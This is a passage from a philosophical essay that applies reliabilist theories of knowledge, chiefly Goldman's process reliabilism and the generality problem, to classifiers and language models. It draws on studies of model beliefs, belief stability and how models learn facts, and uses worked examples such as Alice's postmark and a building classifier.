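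Reliabilists can agree that the parrot knows nothing, because their theory applies only to beliefs and they can deny that the squawk expresses one. But then reliability no longer explains the difference between the parrot and the person. Brandom argues separately that a theory of knowledge built on objective probabilities gives no stable answer about whether a belief is knowledge. In *Inferentialism and knowledge*, Zalabardo (2017) defends such theories against this argument. His defence assumes there is a belief to assess, so it does not solve the problem of the parrot.

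A classifier that returns "barn" is much like the parrot, since it cannot conclude that the thing is a building or that it might hold hay. A language model can draw both conclusions, so it does far better on Brandom's test. Brandom also holds that asserting a claim involves taking responsibility for it, by giving reasons when challenged and withdrawing the claim if those reasons fail. Language models give reasons and retract claims when asked, but it is much harder to say whether that amounts to taking responsibility.

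Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, deny that language models form beliefs. They describe writing an answer as a random walk on a graph, where each point is a piece of text and the model moves between points according to learned probabilities. True and false continuations come from the same distribution, and no part of the process favours the true ones. On this view, an invented fact is a normal product of the process, and an answer is correct when the statistics of text happen to match the facts. More data and larger networks improve the fit to text, but the process is still a random walk.

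Quattrociocchi and colleagues also divide human judgement into seven stages and find a gap between people and models at each. At the first stage, for example, a person hears the tone of voice in "say that again and see what happens", whereas a model given only a transcript may miss the threat. A person reading the transcript would also lack the tone, so part of this gap comes from the difference in input.

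A random walk accurately describes how a model produces text, but that does not show that the model has no beliefs. At each step, the network calculates the probabilities from all the text so far, through many layers. A state that represents Oslo as being in Norway could help determine them. Human speech can likewise be described accurately as a series of muscle contractions, even though speakers have beliefs. The claim that training aims only at fitting text leaves out the later training on problems with checkable answers. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) concludes that such debunking arguments are not decisive. It holds that ordinary ways of talking give some support, though open to correction, for attributing undemanding states such as belief and knowledge to models, and it advises more caution about consciousness.

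Beliefs should also respond to evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) treats a model's stated confidence as its degree of belief and compares it with and without a passage of evidence. When GPT-3.5, now an old model, was given a helpful passage, its average confidence on science questions rose from 0.851 to 0.943 and its accuracy from 67 to 84 per cent. An irrelevant passage lowered its confidence to 0.714, though it should have made no difference. On arithmetic problems with misleading passages, its average confidence was 0.931, but it got only 2.3 per cent right. The model therefore did revise its confidence in response to what it read, but often badly.

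### One number behind sixteen answers

The best evidence that newer models have something like beliefs comes from economics and machine learning. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether a single number could account for many different answers. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three tasks: screening patients for kidney disease, working out whether a certain player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, and forecasting which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher average result. Each model answered 16 questions about each case. Three asked in different ways how likely something was, and thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out.

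Smolin and Wilder then assumed that the model has one degree of belief *z*, between 0 and 1, about each case. If *P* is the probability that the model decides to act, the assumption is that

log(P / (1 − P)) = α + β log(z / (1 − z)), with β > 0.

Each question has its own α and β, which stay the same across cases, and each case has a single *z*, which is used for every question about it. If a model had no consistent view of a case, no value of *z* would fit its answers. For the most capable models, *z* fitted well. When Smolin and Wilder inferred it from one kind of answer and used it to predict the other kind, they ranked roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons correctly. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two numbers per case instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

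Some of the decisions presented the same choice in different terms. A model that should act whenever the probability is above 20 per cent should also accept, at the same probabilities, a bet that gains four points or loses one. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the choice was presented as a bet. This effect had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models that Smolin and Wilder compared on this point.

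These results do not refute Paul's view that language models lack world models. A degree of belief about one yes-or-no question is far less than a world model, which would also have to represent how things affect one another. But the results do count against the idea that a language model has only a separate skill for each kind of task. If it did, there would be no reason to expect its estimate of a patient's risk to predict its decisions about that patient under several different instructions.

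A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the models believe anything, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. An ordinary medical risk score with sixteen decision rules attached would pass their test perfectly, and hardly anyone would say that it has beliefs. But an engineer would have had to connect those rules to the score, whereas nobody built the language models around a single number for each case. That difference gives a judge a good reason to infer a belief from several answers. With the best models, a judge could instead ask once for a probability, which gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of *z*.

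Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning that preceded them. A judge therefore has to say whether a belief belongs to the trained network alone or to the network together with the text it has produced so far. If the text is included, one network can hold different beliefs in two conversations at once.

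### How firmly the beliefs hold

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025), Dies, Maynard and colleagues tested 21 models on true statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India." They asked whether each statement was true, false or neither, then asked again after giving the model a hundred statements about invented things, such as that the city of Norminsk is in Jamoates. The models often withdrew more than half of the true statements they had accepted. Statements from well-known fiction, such as that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, generally caused fewer withdrawals.

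A withdrawal here doesn't necessarily mean the model lost a belief. An answer of "neither true nor false" also counted as a withdrawal, and after a hundred lines about places that don't exist, a model might assume the next question is about fiction too. In a second version of the test, Dies and colleagues retrained a probe with the invented statements labelled as true. The network and its activations stayed the same, so any change in that version came from the probe.

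The 2026 study by Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad measures something closer to firmness of belief. A model may give similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but if it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, the belief about Oslo is more fragile. They define the stability of a believed statement *P* as

γ(P) = number of statements *x* for which Pr(P | x) > t ÷ number of all statements *x*,

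where *x* runs through the other statements in the test set that the model does not disbelieve. The threshold *t* is the lowest support that any believed statement has. To estimate Pr(P | x), they apply a probe to the sentence "Given *x*, *P*." A stability of 0.88 means that the belief stays above the threshold with 88 per cent of the other statements.

Across 12 models, typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. The strength of a belief alone explained less than half of the variation in stability. To test whether stability affected behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs of equal strength and had a user challenge each one three times. The less stable belief changed more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was entirely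 above zero in only 11. One of the three probes they tried also gave less consistent results. The figures depend on the method of estimation, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the exact values.

Stability helps a judge first decide whether there is one lasting state to assess. The judge should not treat it as a measure of reliability, because a false belief that survives every objection would score highly.

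### Doing without belief

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed dropping belief from reliabilism, because much of what animals and people know is skill. A dog can know how to swim without believing anything about water. Guarini, Chauvin and Gorman explain and criticise the proposal in *Reflections on Neurocomputational Reliabilism*, a conference paper from 2011. Churchland looks at the middle layer of a neural network, where each input produces a list of numbers. If each list is treated as the coordinates of a point, inputs the network handles alike lie close together. The network has "representational success" if the distances between its points match real similarities between things, just as a street map is successful if its distances match those between real places. Churchland replaces truth with representational success, and counts a network as reliable if it tends to produce successful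 representations.

Guarini and colleagues tested the idea on networks that classify photographs of faces as male or female. Each network had 5,824 inputs, one for each pixel, 60 units in its middle layer and one output. An output above 0.5 counted as "male" and one below as "female". They had 89 usable photographs. They trained one network on 44 and tested it on the other 45, then did the reverse with a second network. Both networks classified about 89 per cent of the new faces correctly, but they grouped the faces differently in their middle layers. Two more networks, trained on all 89 photographs, classified them all correctly and also differed in how they grouped the faces.

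By Churchland's standard, these networks hold different theories of faces, although they perform equally well. Guarini and colleagues conclude that people call a network reliable because of how well it classifies, before they know anything about its internal distances. They make the same point about a two-year-old who can tell boys from girls. Two faces might also be close by one measure of distance and far apart by another. Unlike street maps, faces have no agreed measure, so it can be unclear whether a network has representational success at all.

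Churchland could reply that the internal distances explain why a network is reliable, even if they do not define its reliability. Guarini and colleagues allow that this might work, but point out that the explanation is weaker if many different arrangements would serve equally well. Their own evidence is limited, since the networks were small and the perfect scores were on photographs the networks had trained on. Representational success is also a property of the whole arrangement of points, so it cannot settle whether the network was right about a particular face. Judging that requires checking whether the network's label for the face is true.

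## Tracing how the belief was produced

After a judge finds a state that could be knowledge, the next step is to work out what produced it and what sustains it. The classic argument for this step is Alvin Goldman's theory of justification, in which whether a belief is justified depends on its history.

### Goldman's two clauses

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) set out to explain why people count some beliefs as justified and others as unjustified, without using terms that presuppose justification, such as "justified", "has good grounds" and "knows". He allowed terms such as "believes", "true", "causes" and "implies". His model was act-utilitarianism, which specifies right actions in non-moral terms, as those that produce at least as much happiness as any alternative. The restriction is useful for judging machines because we can ask what caused a classifier's label and how often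 such labels are true without first settling whether the classifier "has grounds" for the label.

Goldman found the same gap in several older proposals. According to one, a belief is justified if nobody could hold it and be wrong. Every true belief in mathematics meets this condition, because mathematical truths could not have been false. So the proposal counts Nelson as justified in believing a very complex theorem, even though he believes it because of a muddled argument. Its mistake is to ignore why he believes the theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reliabilism makes the same point about inference with the case of Arthur, who justifiably believes some premises from which a conclusion follows. He also believes the conclusion, but only because he hopes it is true. His premises do not justify that belief, since they played no part in producing it.

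Goldman then compared good causes of belief with bad ones. Perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection usually lead to true beliefs, whereas guesswork, wishful thinking and hasty generalisation often lead to false ones. This contrast led him to process reliabilism, which also explains why some beliefs are more justified than others. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is more justified in believing that it is one than someone who glimpses it far away, because people make more mistakes from brief, distant glimpses.

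The theory has one clause for beliefs that do not rest on other beliefs and another for beliefs that do:

- If a belief results from a reliable process that has no beliefs among its inputs, the belief is justified.
- If a belief results from a conditionally reliable process that works on other beliefs, and those beliefs are themselves justified, the belief is justified.

No other beliefs are justified. The clause for inferred beliefs requires the process to be only conditionally reliable, because even good reasoning can lead from false premises to a false conclusion, and memory cannot return a true belief if the original was false. It also requires the input beliefs to be justified. Goldman admits that it is tempting to call someone who reasons flawlessly from prejudices justified, because the last stage was done well, but he denies that this kind of justification is closely related to knowledge.

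Goldman calls his theory historical, in contrast to theories on which justification depends only on the believer's state at the time. The two kinds of theory can disagree when someone has forgotten their evidence. Many people believe that Lincoln was born in 1809 but cannot remember where they learned it. If they once had compelling evidence and memory has preserved the belief, it is still justified, even though they could not now defend it.

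Goldman discusses a problem with long histories in a note. Each step may be reliable while the whole chain is not, as in Dretske's chain of copies. Suppose a chain has ten steps, each of which preserves the truth 95 per cent of the time, and errors are independent and never cancel out. The truth then survives all ten steps only about 60 per cent of the time, yet the two clauses would still count the final belief as justified. Goldman replied that he was describing the ordinary idea of justification, which people formed without noticing this problem, and that a theory with other aims could be stricter. A stricter theory is worthwhile for language models because the chains behind their answers are long.

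### Alice, her uncle and the chatbot

Nora Ammann's essay *Epistemic justification in (Hu)man and Machine* compares two routes to the same answer. Alice tells her friends at dinner that she is flying to Rome, Italy's capital. Bob asks a chatbot called ChatAI for the capital of Italy, and it also gives Rome. Alice's belief came about in four steps:

1. Her uncle told her that he was moving to the capital of Italy, and she believed him.
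2. She remembered this for a few weeks.
3. A letter from him arrived, and she saw that it had a Rome postmark.
4. She inferred that Rome is the capital of Italy.

Seeing the postmark is perception, which needs no premises. Memory and inference both work on earlier beliefs. To make the inference, Alice must also assume, perhaps without ever putting it into words, that her uncle posts his letters in the city where he lives.

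Now suppose the uncle thinks Milan is the capital and moves there. His letter has a Milan postmark, and the same reasoning leads Alice to believe that Milan is the capital. The essay concludes that flawless reasoning from wrong premises gives no justification, and it amends reliabilism to require justified premises. But a premise can be justified and false. If people who announce a move to a country's capital are nearly always right about which city that is, Alice's belief about Milan is justified under Goldman's clauses, but it isn't knowledge because it is false. Her belief would be unjustified if she had acquired the premise unreliably, for instance by believing whatever anyone tells her.

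The postmark does not confirm the part that went wrong, although it looks like independent confirmation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a similar case, in which Mary says that Joan is in Arkansas and a card from Joan then arrives with an Arkansas postmark. That card directly supports what Mary said, whereas Alice's postmark shows only where her uncle is. It would look just as convincing if he had moved to the wrong city.

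### Where the tracing can stop

If inferred beliefs need justified premises, and those premises need justified premises in turn, the tracing could go on for ever. The essay mentions several answers. The philosopher Peter Klein sees no problem with an endless chain of reasons that never repeats. A pragmatist can test whether a belief is useful without appealing to a further belief. Goldman answers that the chain can end at a belief produced by a reliable process that takes no beliefs as inputs. Perception is the obvious candidate, and the believer does not need evidence that perception is reliable.

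Ammann notes the objection that people's existing beliefs may always influence what they perceive. A birdwatcher who expects a kestrel may see one where someone else sees a brown bird. Goldman could treat the birdwatcher's belief as partly inferred and look for an earlier stage of perception at which to stop tracing. Psychologists would have to determine whether anything produced at that stage counts as a belief.

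Testimony raises a different question about where to stop tracing. Goldman, with some hesitation, counted only events inside the believer's nervous system as part of the process. By that rule, how Alice's uncle learned about Italy is not part of the history of her belief. The epistemologist Sanford Goldberg rejects the rule. In his 2010 example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker forms a belief by perception in a way that falls just short of what justification requires. A hearer understands the speaker correctly and believes what the speaker says. Goldberg argues that the weakness in the speaker's process leaves the hearer's belief unjustified too, so the hearer does not know, even if the belief is true.

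*Anti-Individualism*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of an earlier book by Goldberg, lists his conditions for gaining knowledge from testimony. The speaker must be reliable, and the hearer must reliably understand what the speaker says and distinguish reliable speakers from unreliable ones. In *Testimonial reliance*, Goldberg (2024) argues that theories confined to the individual hearer cannot represent important features of relying on someone's word.

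A reliabilist who keeps to Goldman's rule can agree that the hearer lacks knowledge but explain it differently. On this view the hearer's belief is justified, but its truth is partly luck, as with the woman who read the stopped clock. The two sides disagree about whether the speaker's reliability affects justification or luck, but both must consider that reliability to decide whether the hearer knows. Anyone judging knowledge therefore has to ask about Alice's uncle. Judging what a language model knows also requires asking about its sources, because it learns nearly everything from what people wrote.

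### From labels and text to weights

The history of an image classifier's label begins with people looking at photographs and recording what they see. The training program then changes each weight *w* by gradient descent:

new *w* = old *w* − η × (rate at which the loss changes with *w*),

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose that the network gives a picture a probability of 0.3 for "barn" and 0.7 for "church", and that the recorded label is "barn". With the loss −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the recorded label, the loss changes at a rate of 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 with the network's raw score for "barn" and 0.7 − 0 = 0.7 with its raw score for "church". The step therefore changes the weights so as to raise the score for "barn" and lower the one for "church". If the building is really a church and the labeller made a mistake, the arithmetic is exactly the same,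 because nothing in the procedure compares the label with the building.

The finished network works on pixels, which are not beliefs, so it fits most naturally under Goldman's clause for beliefs that don't rest on other beliefs. Under that clause, wrong labels matter only to the extent that they make the network wrong about new pictures. A few scattered mistakes among thousands of labels usually do little harm, because the other pictures push the weights the opposite way. A mistake that all the labellers share is more serious, because the network will learn it and test pictures labelled by the same people will not reveal it.

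ChatAI's answer has a longer history. People learned from maps, schools or official documents that Rome is the capital of Italy. Some of them wrote it down, and others copied what they wrote. Developers collected and filtered the text, then ran a training program that used the same rule, with the next piece of text in place of the label. Wherever "Rome" followed "the capital of Italy is" in the text, the training step made "Rome" more probable after those words. Later training taught the network to reply to questions like Bob's. An error can enter at any of these stages. Agreement across the corpus is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a thousand pages may all copy one source.

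### How networks acquire facts

Developers can rarely trace a particular answer back through a real corpus, so researchers study the process with invented facts. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained small networks on biographies of fictional people in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025). Each person had a name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The tests used sentences that the network had not seen for that person, so it could not pass by repeating a memorised sentence.

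The networks learned in three phases. They first learned the overall statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. Their performance then plateaued for a long time at the level achievable with those statistics alone. They began to link particular people to their attributes only after this plateau. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people in the data, and shortened when some people appeared much more often than others. During the plateau, the networks developed the attention patterns that let them use a person's name to recall an attribute. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new network the patterns from a fully trained one, the plateau disappeared.

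A network on the plateau will sometimes give the right birthplace because many people were born there. Its answer then does not depend on what the text said about that person, much as Arthur's conclusion does not depend on his premises. In the third phase, as soon as the networks began to learn about individuals, they also became overconfident about people who were not in the training data. Further training on new people quickly damaged what they had learned about the old ones. Zucchet and colleagues use "knowledge" for stored information about the training data that does not depend on its exact wording, so a network can have knowledge of a biography that is true of nobody.

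With real text, it is hard to say when a model learned something. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) trained models on about five billion pieces of Wikipedia text and measured how recall changed with how often a fact had appeared in training, rather than looking for a moment of learning. Frequency is only part of the explanation. *LMEnt* (2025) found that models kept learning and forgetting facts throughout pretraining. They forgot about 5 per cent of facts that appeared more than a thousand times, and learned 8 per cent of those that appeared ten times or fewer. Some of this history may be recoverable from the network itself, since *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that a model's activations linearly encode how recently it learned something.

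What a model learns later can determine whether it keeps an earlier fact. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a small Qwen3 model twenty invented facts one after another, including that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They taught the facts either by repeating a statement in two fixed formats or through 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences. They then asked the model new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. After being taught all twenty facts, the model correctly answered 1 per cent of questions about the first nineteen when trained on repeated statements, and 46 per cent when trained on varied examples.

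In another experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten unrelated ones. The model answered 8 or 9 per cent of questions about the first fact correctly when they taught the later facts by repetition, and 44 to 48 per cent when they used varied examples. How they had taught the first fact made no clear difference. As with Unger's rosebush, the belief depended on what sustained it, which here included how they taught the later facts.

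Facts that the model could no longer use often left a trace, which a judge who looked only at its answers would miss. In 54 cases, the model had learned a fact by repetition but failed every question about it. The statement of the fact still typically kept 69 per cent of the log-probability it had gained in training.

The direction in which a model learns a fact matters too. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports a test in which models learned sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'" and then had to produce the name from the description. Models with ordinary next-word training scored close to zero, a failure called the reversal curse. Two kinds of training in which the model fills in hidden words raised the score to 45 and 86 per cent. If that training never required the model to predict the name, the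 score fell back to zero. Even in the successful models, the internal states for the two directions stayed far apart, as if each model had stored two separate facts.

Models can learn that "father of" and "son of" are inverse relations and still fail to recall a fact in reverse. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained models from scratch on invented families. After reading that A is the father of B, the models could answer "Who is the son of A?" with over 95 per cent accuracy in the best conditions, although the text never stated the answer. They did much worse on "Who is the father of B?", which the text had answered. The first question follows the order of the original sentence, from A to B, and the second reverses it. For facts about people's jobs, which the training text gave in both orders, the gap almost disappeared. *Breaking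 the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified model that training on one direction alone leaves the weights for the other at zero.

The networks in these experiments are far smaller than the leading commercial models, so the percentages will not apply to those models. But the results show that a judge has to trace the history of the particular answer. Plenty of text mentions Rome and Italy in both orders, so ChatAI should be able to answer either question, but its training text may state an obscure fact in only one order.

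### Inherited constraint and live correction

If Italy moved its capital tomorrow, ChatAI's weights would stay the same and it would still answer "Rome". In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) uses this point to distinguish derivative from live answerability. An output is answerable to a fact if a mismatch between them can affect what a system produces, accepts or withdraws. People who wrote about capitals checked maps and corrected one another, and training can preserve the effects of those corrections. Derivative answerability is this inherited constraint. Live answerability requires that there is currently some way for a new mismatch to change the output.

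Corrections a model inherits from the past count toward knowledge only if they were aimed at the facts. Propaganda is also heavily revised, but its writers revise it to persuade people, and a model trained on it inherits the results. Training against a proof checker or software tests is better in this respect, because errors are corrected while training runs. Once training ends, the model has only the inherited effects of those corrections. It may have learned arithmetic very well and still be unable to tell whether today's sales figure is right.

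Reynolds assesses the whole arrangement that produces an answer, which includes any documents, tools and human reviewers that can still affect it. The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" has strong support if it comes from a calibrated instrument whose logs would expose an error. It has weak support if a model produced it because reports of that kind usually contain such numbers. Different additions supply different routes:

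| Addition | What it supplies | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of documents | Current records | The index is out of date, or the passage matches only the wording of the question |
| Calculator, database or instrument | A calculation, a record or a measurement | The model calls the wrong tool or makes no use of the result |
| Running code | Error messages and failed tests that can guide a revision | The tests do not cover the error |
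| Comparing several answers from one model | A check on consistency | The answers share the same error |
| Images or sound | Something to perceive | A picture does not replace a calibrated measurement |

Correcting errors takes more than a live route. Information about the fact must reach the arrangement, and some part of the arrangement must detect the mismatch. The check must not repeat the original error, and it must identify what is wrong specifically enough to guide a correction. Its result must also be able to change the output in time. A thermometer with a separate monitor fails this last condition if everyone ignores the monitor's correct alerts. Corrections can also be short-lived. If Bob corrects ChatAI, the correction normally lasts only for that conversation and does not carry over to the next user.

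Reynolds treats reliability as a separate matter. For a fact as stable as Italy's capital, inherited constraint may be enough to make a model highly reliable. Under Goldman's theory, that reliability would be enough, at least for justification. Live routes matter most for recent events, local conditions and new measurements. Reynolds's claims about where each route helps are still predictions. In one proposed experiment, retrieval should help with medical questions that published guidelines answer, and a measuring tool should help with questions about a particular patient's current condition. If retrieval alone helped equally with both kinds of question, that would count against the distinction between routes.

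### When a tool returns a model's own kind of text

Romanchuk and Bondar warn in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (January 2026) that tools can make weak support look strong. Their subject is agents, which are programs in which a language model calls tools and uses the results to decide what to do next. Many agents record every tool result as an observation. Suppose one of the tools is a second language model, set up as a medical expert, and it suggests pneumonia with a confidence of 0.65. The agent records this as an observation and then states the diagnosis as a fact, although nobody has examined the patient or added any other evidence. They call this "semantic laundering". They propose separating tools that generate statements, such as language models, from tools that observe the world, such as sensors, and tools that compute results from observations. An agent would then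 never record a generated statement as an observation.

They also argue that better models cannot solve the problem, and that it is circular for one language model to check another if the program treats both models' statements as the same kind of thing. A reliabilist has reason to resist this stronger claim. A radiologist's opinion is a statement too, and patients can gain knowledge from a radiologist who is usually right. If the second model is usually right about pneumonia and seldom makes the same mistakes as the first, its agreement is evidence. Reynolds's condition that a check must not repeat the original error fits the reliabilist view better than a ban on generated statements, because testers can measure how often two models are wrong about the same cases.

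A program can go wrong if it trusts a result merely because it came from a tool. Sorting tools by type will not always help, since a database may contain records that a language model wrote, and a web search may return machine-written pages. Anyone judging the result then has to trace it past the tool to the person, instrument or model that first produced it.

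## Choosing how to describe the process

Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree close to the house and believes that a maple is there. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, use this case to show that tracing a belief's history doesn't settle which type of process to judge it by. The process Smith used can be described as vision, as identifying a tree by its leaf shape or, because a window pane is solid, as identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction. Vision is fairly reliable and identifying a maple by its leaf shape is more reliable, but people can hardly ever identify a tree behind a solid obstruction. Smith plainly knows that the maple is there, but reliabilism implies this only if the relevant type is one of the reliable ones.

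Conee and Feldman set three conditions on a solution to this generality problem, and they call the prospects of finding one that meets them "worse than bleak". First, the solution must follow a general rule. A reliabilist who picks a type for each case after deciding whether the belief is justified is like a racing tipster who says that "the suitable type" of horse wins and works out which type that was after the race. Second, the rule must pick types whose success rates match how justified the beliefs seem. Third, the rule must not rely on the notion of justification itself, for instance by sorting all beliefs into those based on adequate evidence and those that are not.

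An invented example puts numbers on the problem. A classifier labels 10,000 photographs of buildings, with these results:

| Photographs | Right | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9,280 | 10,000 | 92.8% |
| Taken by day | 8,730 | 9,000 | 97% |
| Taken at night | 550 | 1,000 | 55% |
| Taken at night with flash | 180 | 200 | 90% |
| Taken at night without flash | 370 | 800 | 46.25% |

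The process that labelled a particular flash picture can be described, more and more narrowly, as labelling a photograph, a night photograph or a flash photograph. If justification needs a success rate of, say, 85 per cent, the process counts as reliable under the first description, unreliable under the second and reliable under the third.

### Narrowing until nothing more makes a difference

James Beebe proposed a statistical rule in 2004, which Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, set out and criticise. Beebe first requires that all the tokens of a type solve the same kind of problem, by the same algorithm, in systems with the same basic capacities. This still leaves far too many types, because adding "on a Wednesday" to one that qualifies gives another that qualifies. Beebe therefore chooses the broadest qualifying type T that is statistically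 uniform, which means that for every further feature F,

P(true belief | T and F) = P(true belief | T).

The network runs the same algorithm on all 10,000 photographs, so the search starts with all of them. Darkness changes the success rate, so the type narrows to night photographs, and flash changes it again, which narrows the type to the 200 flash photographs. If nothing else made a difference, the search would stop there, with a success rate of 90 per cent. The day of the week would not narrow the type further, because the network does no better on Wednesday's pictures than on Thursday's.

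Dutant and Olsson point out that whether the belief is true also always makes a difference to the success rate. The 180 correctly labelled flash pictures have a success rate of 100 per cent and the other 20 have a rate of zero, so the flash type is not uniform and the search must go on. The search ends with a perfectly reliable process if this picture's label is right and a perfectly unreliable one if it is wrong. Reliability is then the same thing as truth, so a lucky guess counts as justified.

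They try several repairs. One is to count only features that move the rate across the threshold for justification. If the threshold is 85 per cent, moving from all the flash pictures to the 20 failures still counts, because the rate falls from 90 per cent to zero. Another is to count only features that change the rate by at least 20 percentage points. Moving to the 180 successes then doesn't count, because it raises the rate by only 10 points, but moving to the failures still does, so the collapse happens anyway.

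A better repair comes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, whose work on probability was Beebe's model. Salmon ruled out any feature that one can identify only by referring to the outcome, such as "correctly labelled". But other features can cause similar problems. Dutant and Olsson imagine a man who calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. His method is bad, but it does very well in the vicinity of maples, and "in the vicinity of maples" does not obviously refer to the outcome. The rule would then count his belief as justified whenever he was near one. Dutant and Olsson conclude that the rule measures how likely this belief was to be true in these exact circumstances, which can be high even when the method is poor. Samuel Kampa has since offered a revised statistical rule, which Tolly (2019) argues against in *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*.

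### Algorithm and parameters

Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, keeps the algorithm and replaces the statistical test with a causal one. An algorithm is a step-by-step way of getting from inputs to outputs. There are several algorithms for multiplying two numbers, such as looking up the answer in a table, repeated addition, and the method children learn at school. A parameter is a general psychological variable that affects processing in a lawlike way, such as attention, mood or the contrast of the image on the retina. The relevant type is the complete algorithm with its parameter values. Truth cannot be a parameter, because a belief's being true does not alter the steps that led to it, so Lyons's rule avoids the collapse that defeated Beebe's.

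Lyons also needs to keep the types from becoming narrower in other ways, since one could always describe recognising dogs and recognising cats as two algorithms. Lyons counts them as one algorithm if no damage to the brain could remove the first ability and leave the second. Lyons also says that the difference between a dog's shape and a cat's shape is a difference of "mere content" rather than a parameter, because no psychological law concerns it.

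Lyons wrote about human minds, but the proposal also fits the flash picture fairly well. The network does the same arithmetic on every photograph, so the algorithm does not separate them. Brightness and contrast are plausible parameters, because they vary across pictures of every kind of building and engineers can test whether they have systematic effects. In the version that Lyons works out in most detail, parameters must be internal to the system, so the flash itself is not one. Only its effect on the pixels then matters, and a flash picture as bright and clear as a daytime one would belong with the daytime pictures. The success rate needed for Lyons's rule may be close to 90 per cent, but the table does not give it, because it sorts pictures by how the photographer took them.

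The process type should not also specify the kind of building, for a reason Lyons gives that is easiest to see in arithmetic. Someone who multiplies by adding the two numbers will correctly say that 2 × 2 is 4, but 2 and 2 is the only one of the 100 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 10 for which this method works. "Adding in order to multiply 2 by 2" is a perfectly reliable type, yet hardly anyone would call the belief justified. The particular numbers are only the content the process works on, so the relevant success rate is the 1 per cent across all the pairs.

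The same reasoning applies to failures. Suppose a birdwatcher uses one good algorithm for all birds but is consistently wrong about one species. On Lyons's view, the false beliefs about that species are as justified as all the others. Some reliabilists find this unacceptable. Lyons replies that in real cases the parameters usually differ too. For example, someone might check seven features to identify a blue jay but only two to identify a crow.

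Flash pictures, like 2 × 2, are a small group on which a method does unusually well. If the network does well on them because a flash makes any building easier to make out, the 90 per cent rate reflects something general about how the network works. But suppose the network called every night picture a church, and 180 of the 200 flash pictures happened to show churches. The rate would still be 90 per cent, but it would be worth no more than the right answer to 2 × 2. A judge therefore needs to know why the narrower type has a higher rate, which the rate alone won't show.

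### Typing by evidence

Juan Comesaña proposed in 2006 that the relevant type is believing *p* on the basis of evidence *E*, where *p* and *E* are the actual belief and evidence. For a person who sees only the label "barn", the evidence is that label. The type then covers every photograph that the network labels "barn", by day or night, and the flash is not part of the description. For the network, the nearest thing to evidence is the exact set of pixels. A fixed network always gives the same pixels the same label, so its success rate on them is usually either 100 per cent or zero, and the process again counts as reliable just when the label is true. *Solving the Current Generality Problem* likewise objects that Comesaña's types are too specific.

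Lyons objects instead that this typing ignores how the believer gets from the evidence to the belief. Conee and Feldman's example against a similar proposal illustrates the problem. Jones counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm because he thinks nine is the magic number for elms. Only elms have leaves that look like that, so believing that a tree is an elm on the basis of such a leaf is a very reliable type, even though Jones used numerology. Counting an expert's botanical knowledge as further evidence would distinguish the expert from Jones, but it would not make Jones's own type any less reliable.

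### How people ordinarily name processes

Most people would say that Smith came to believe in the maple by seeing it. Olsson's *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem* (2016) bases a solution on this kind of agreement. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people prefer names at a middle level of generality, such as "chair" rather than "furniture" or "kitchen chair". In one of her studies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, at least 530 of 540 responses agreed on the middle-level word. Such words are broad but still informative. "Chair" implies legs and a seat, whereas "furniture" implies very little and "kitchen chair" adds almost nothing to "chair". Olsson expects people to describe processes in the same way, preferring the middle-level "seeing" to "perceiving" or "seeing clearly".

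Martin Jönsson tested this idea in *A Reliabilism Built on Cognitive Convergence* (2013). Participants watched clips of characters reaching conclusions, then described in their own words how the characters had done so. They tended to choose the same verbs. In a further experiment, judgements of how reliable these processes were correlated very strongly with judgements of whether the beliefs were justified and whether they were knowledge. Olsson had read Conee and Feldman as predicting that people would disagree about reliability unless someone had first named a type of process for them, and the results count against that prediction. Unlike words for furniture, however, the verbs do not fall into a neat hierarchy, as Jönsson reports in *Linguistic Convergence in Verbs for Belief-forming Processes*.

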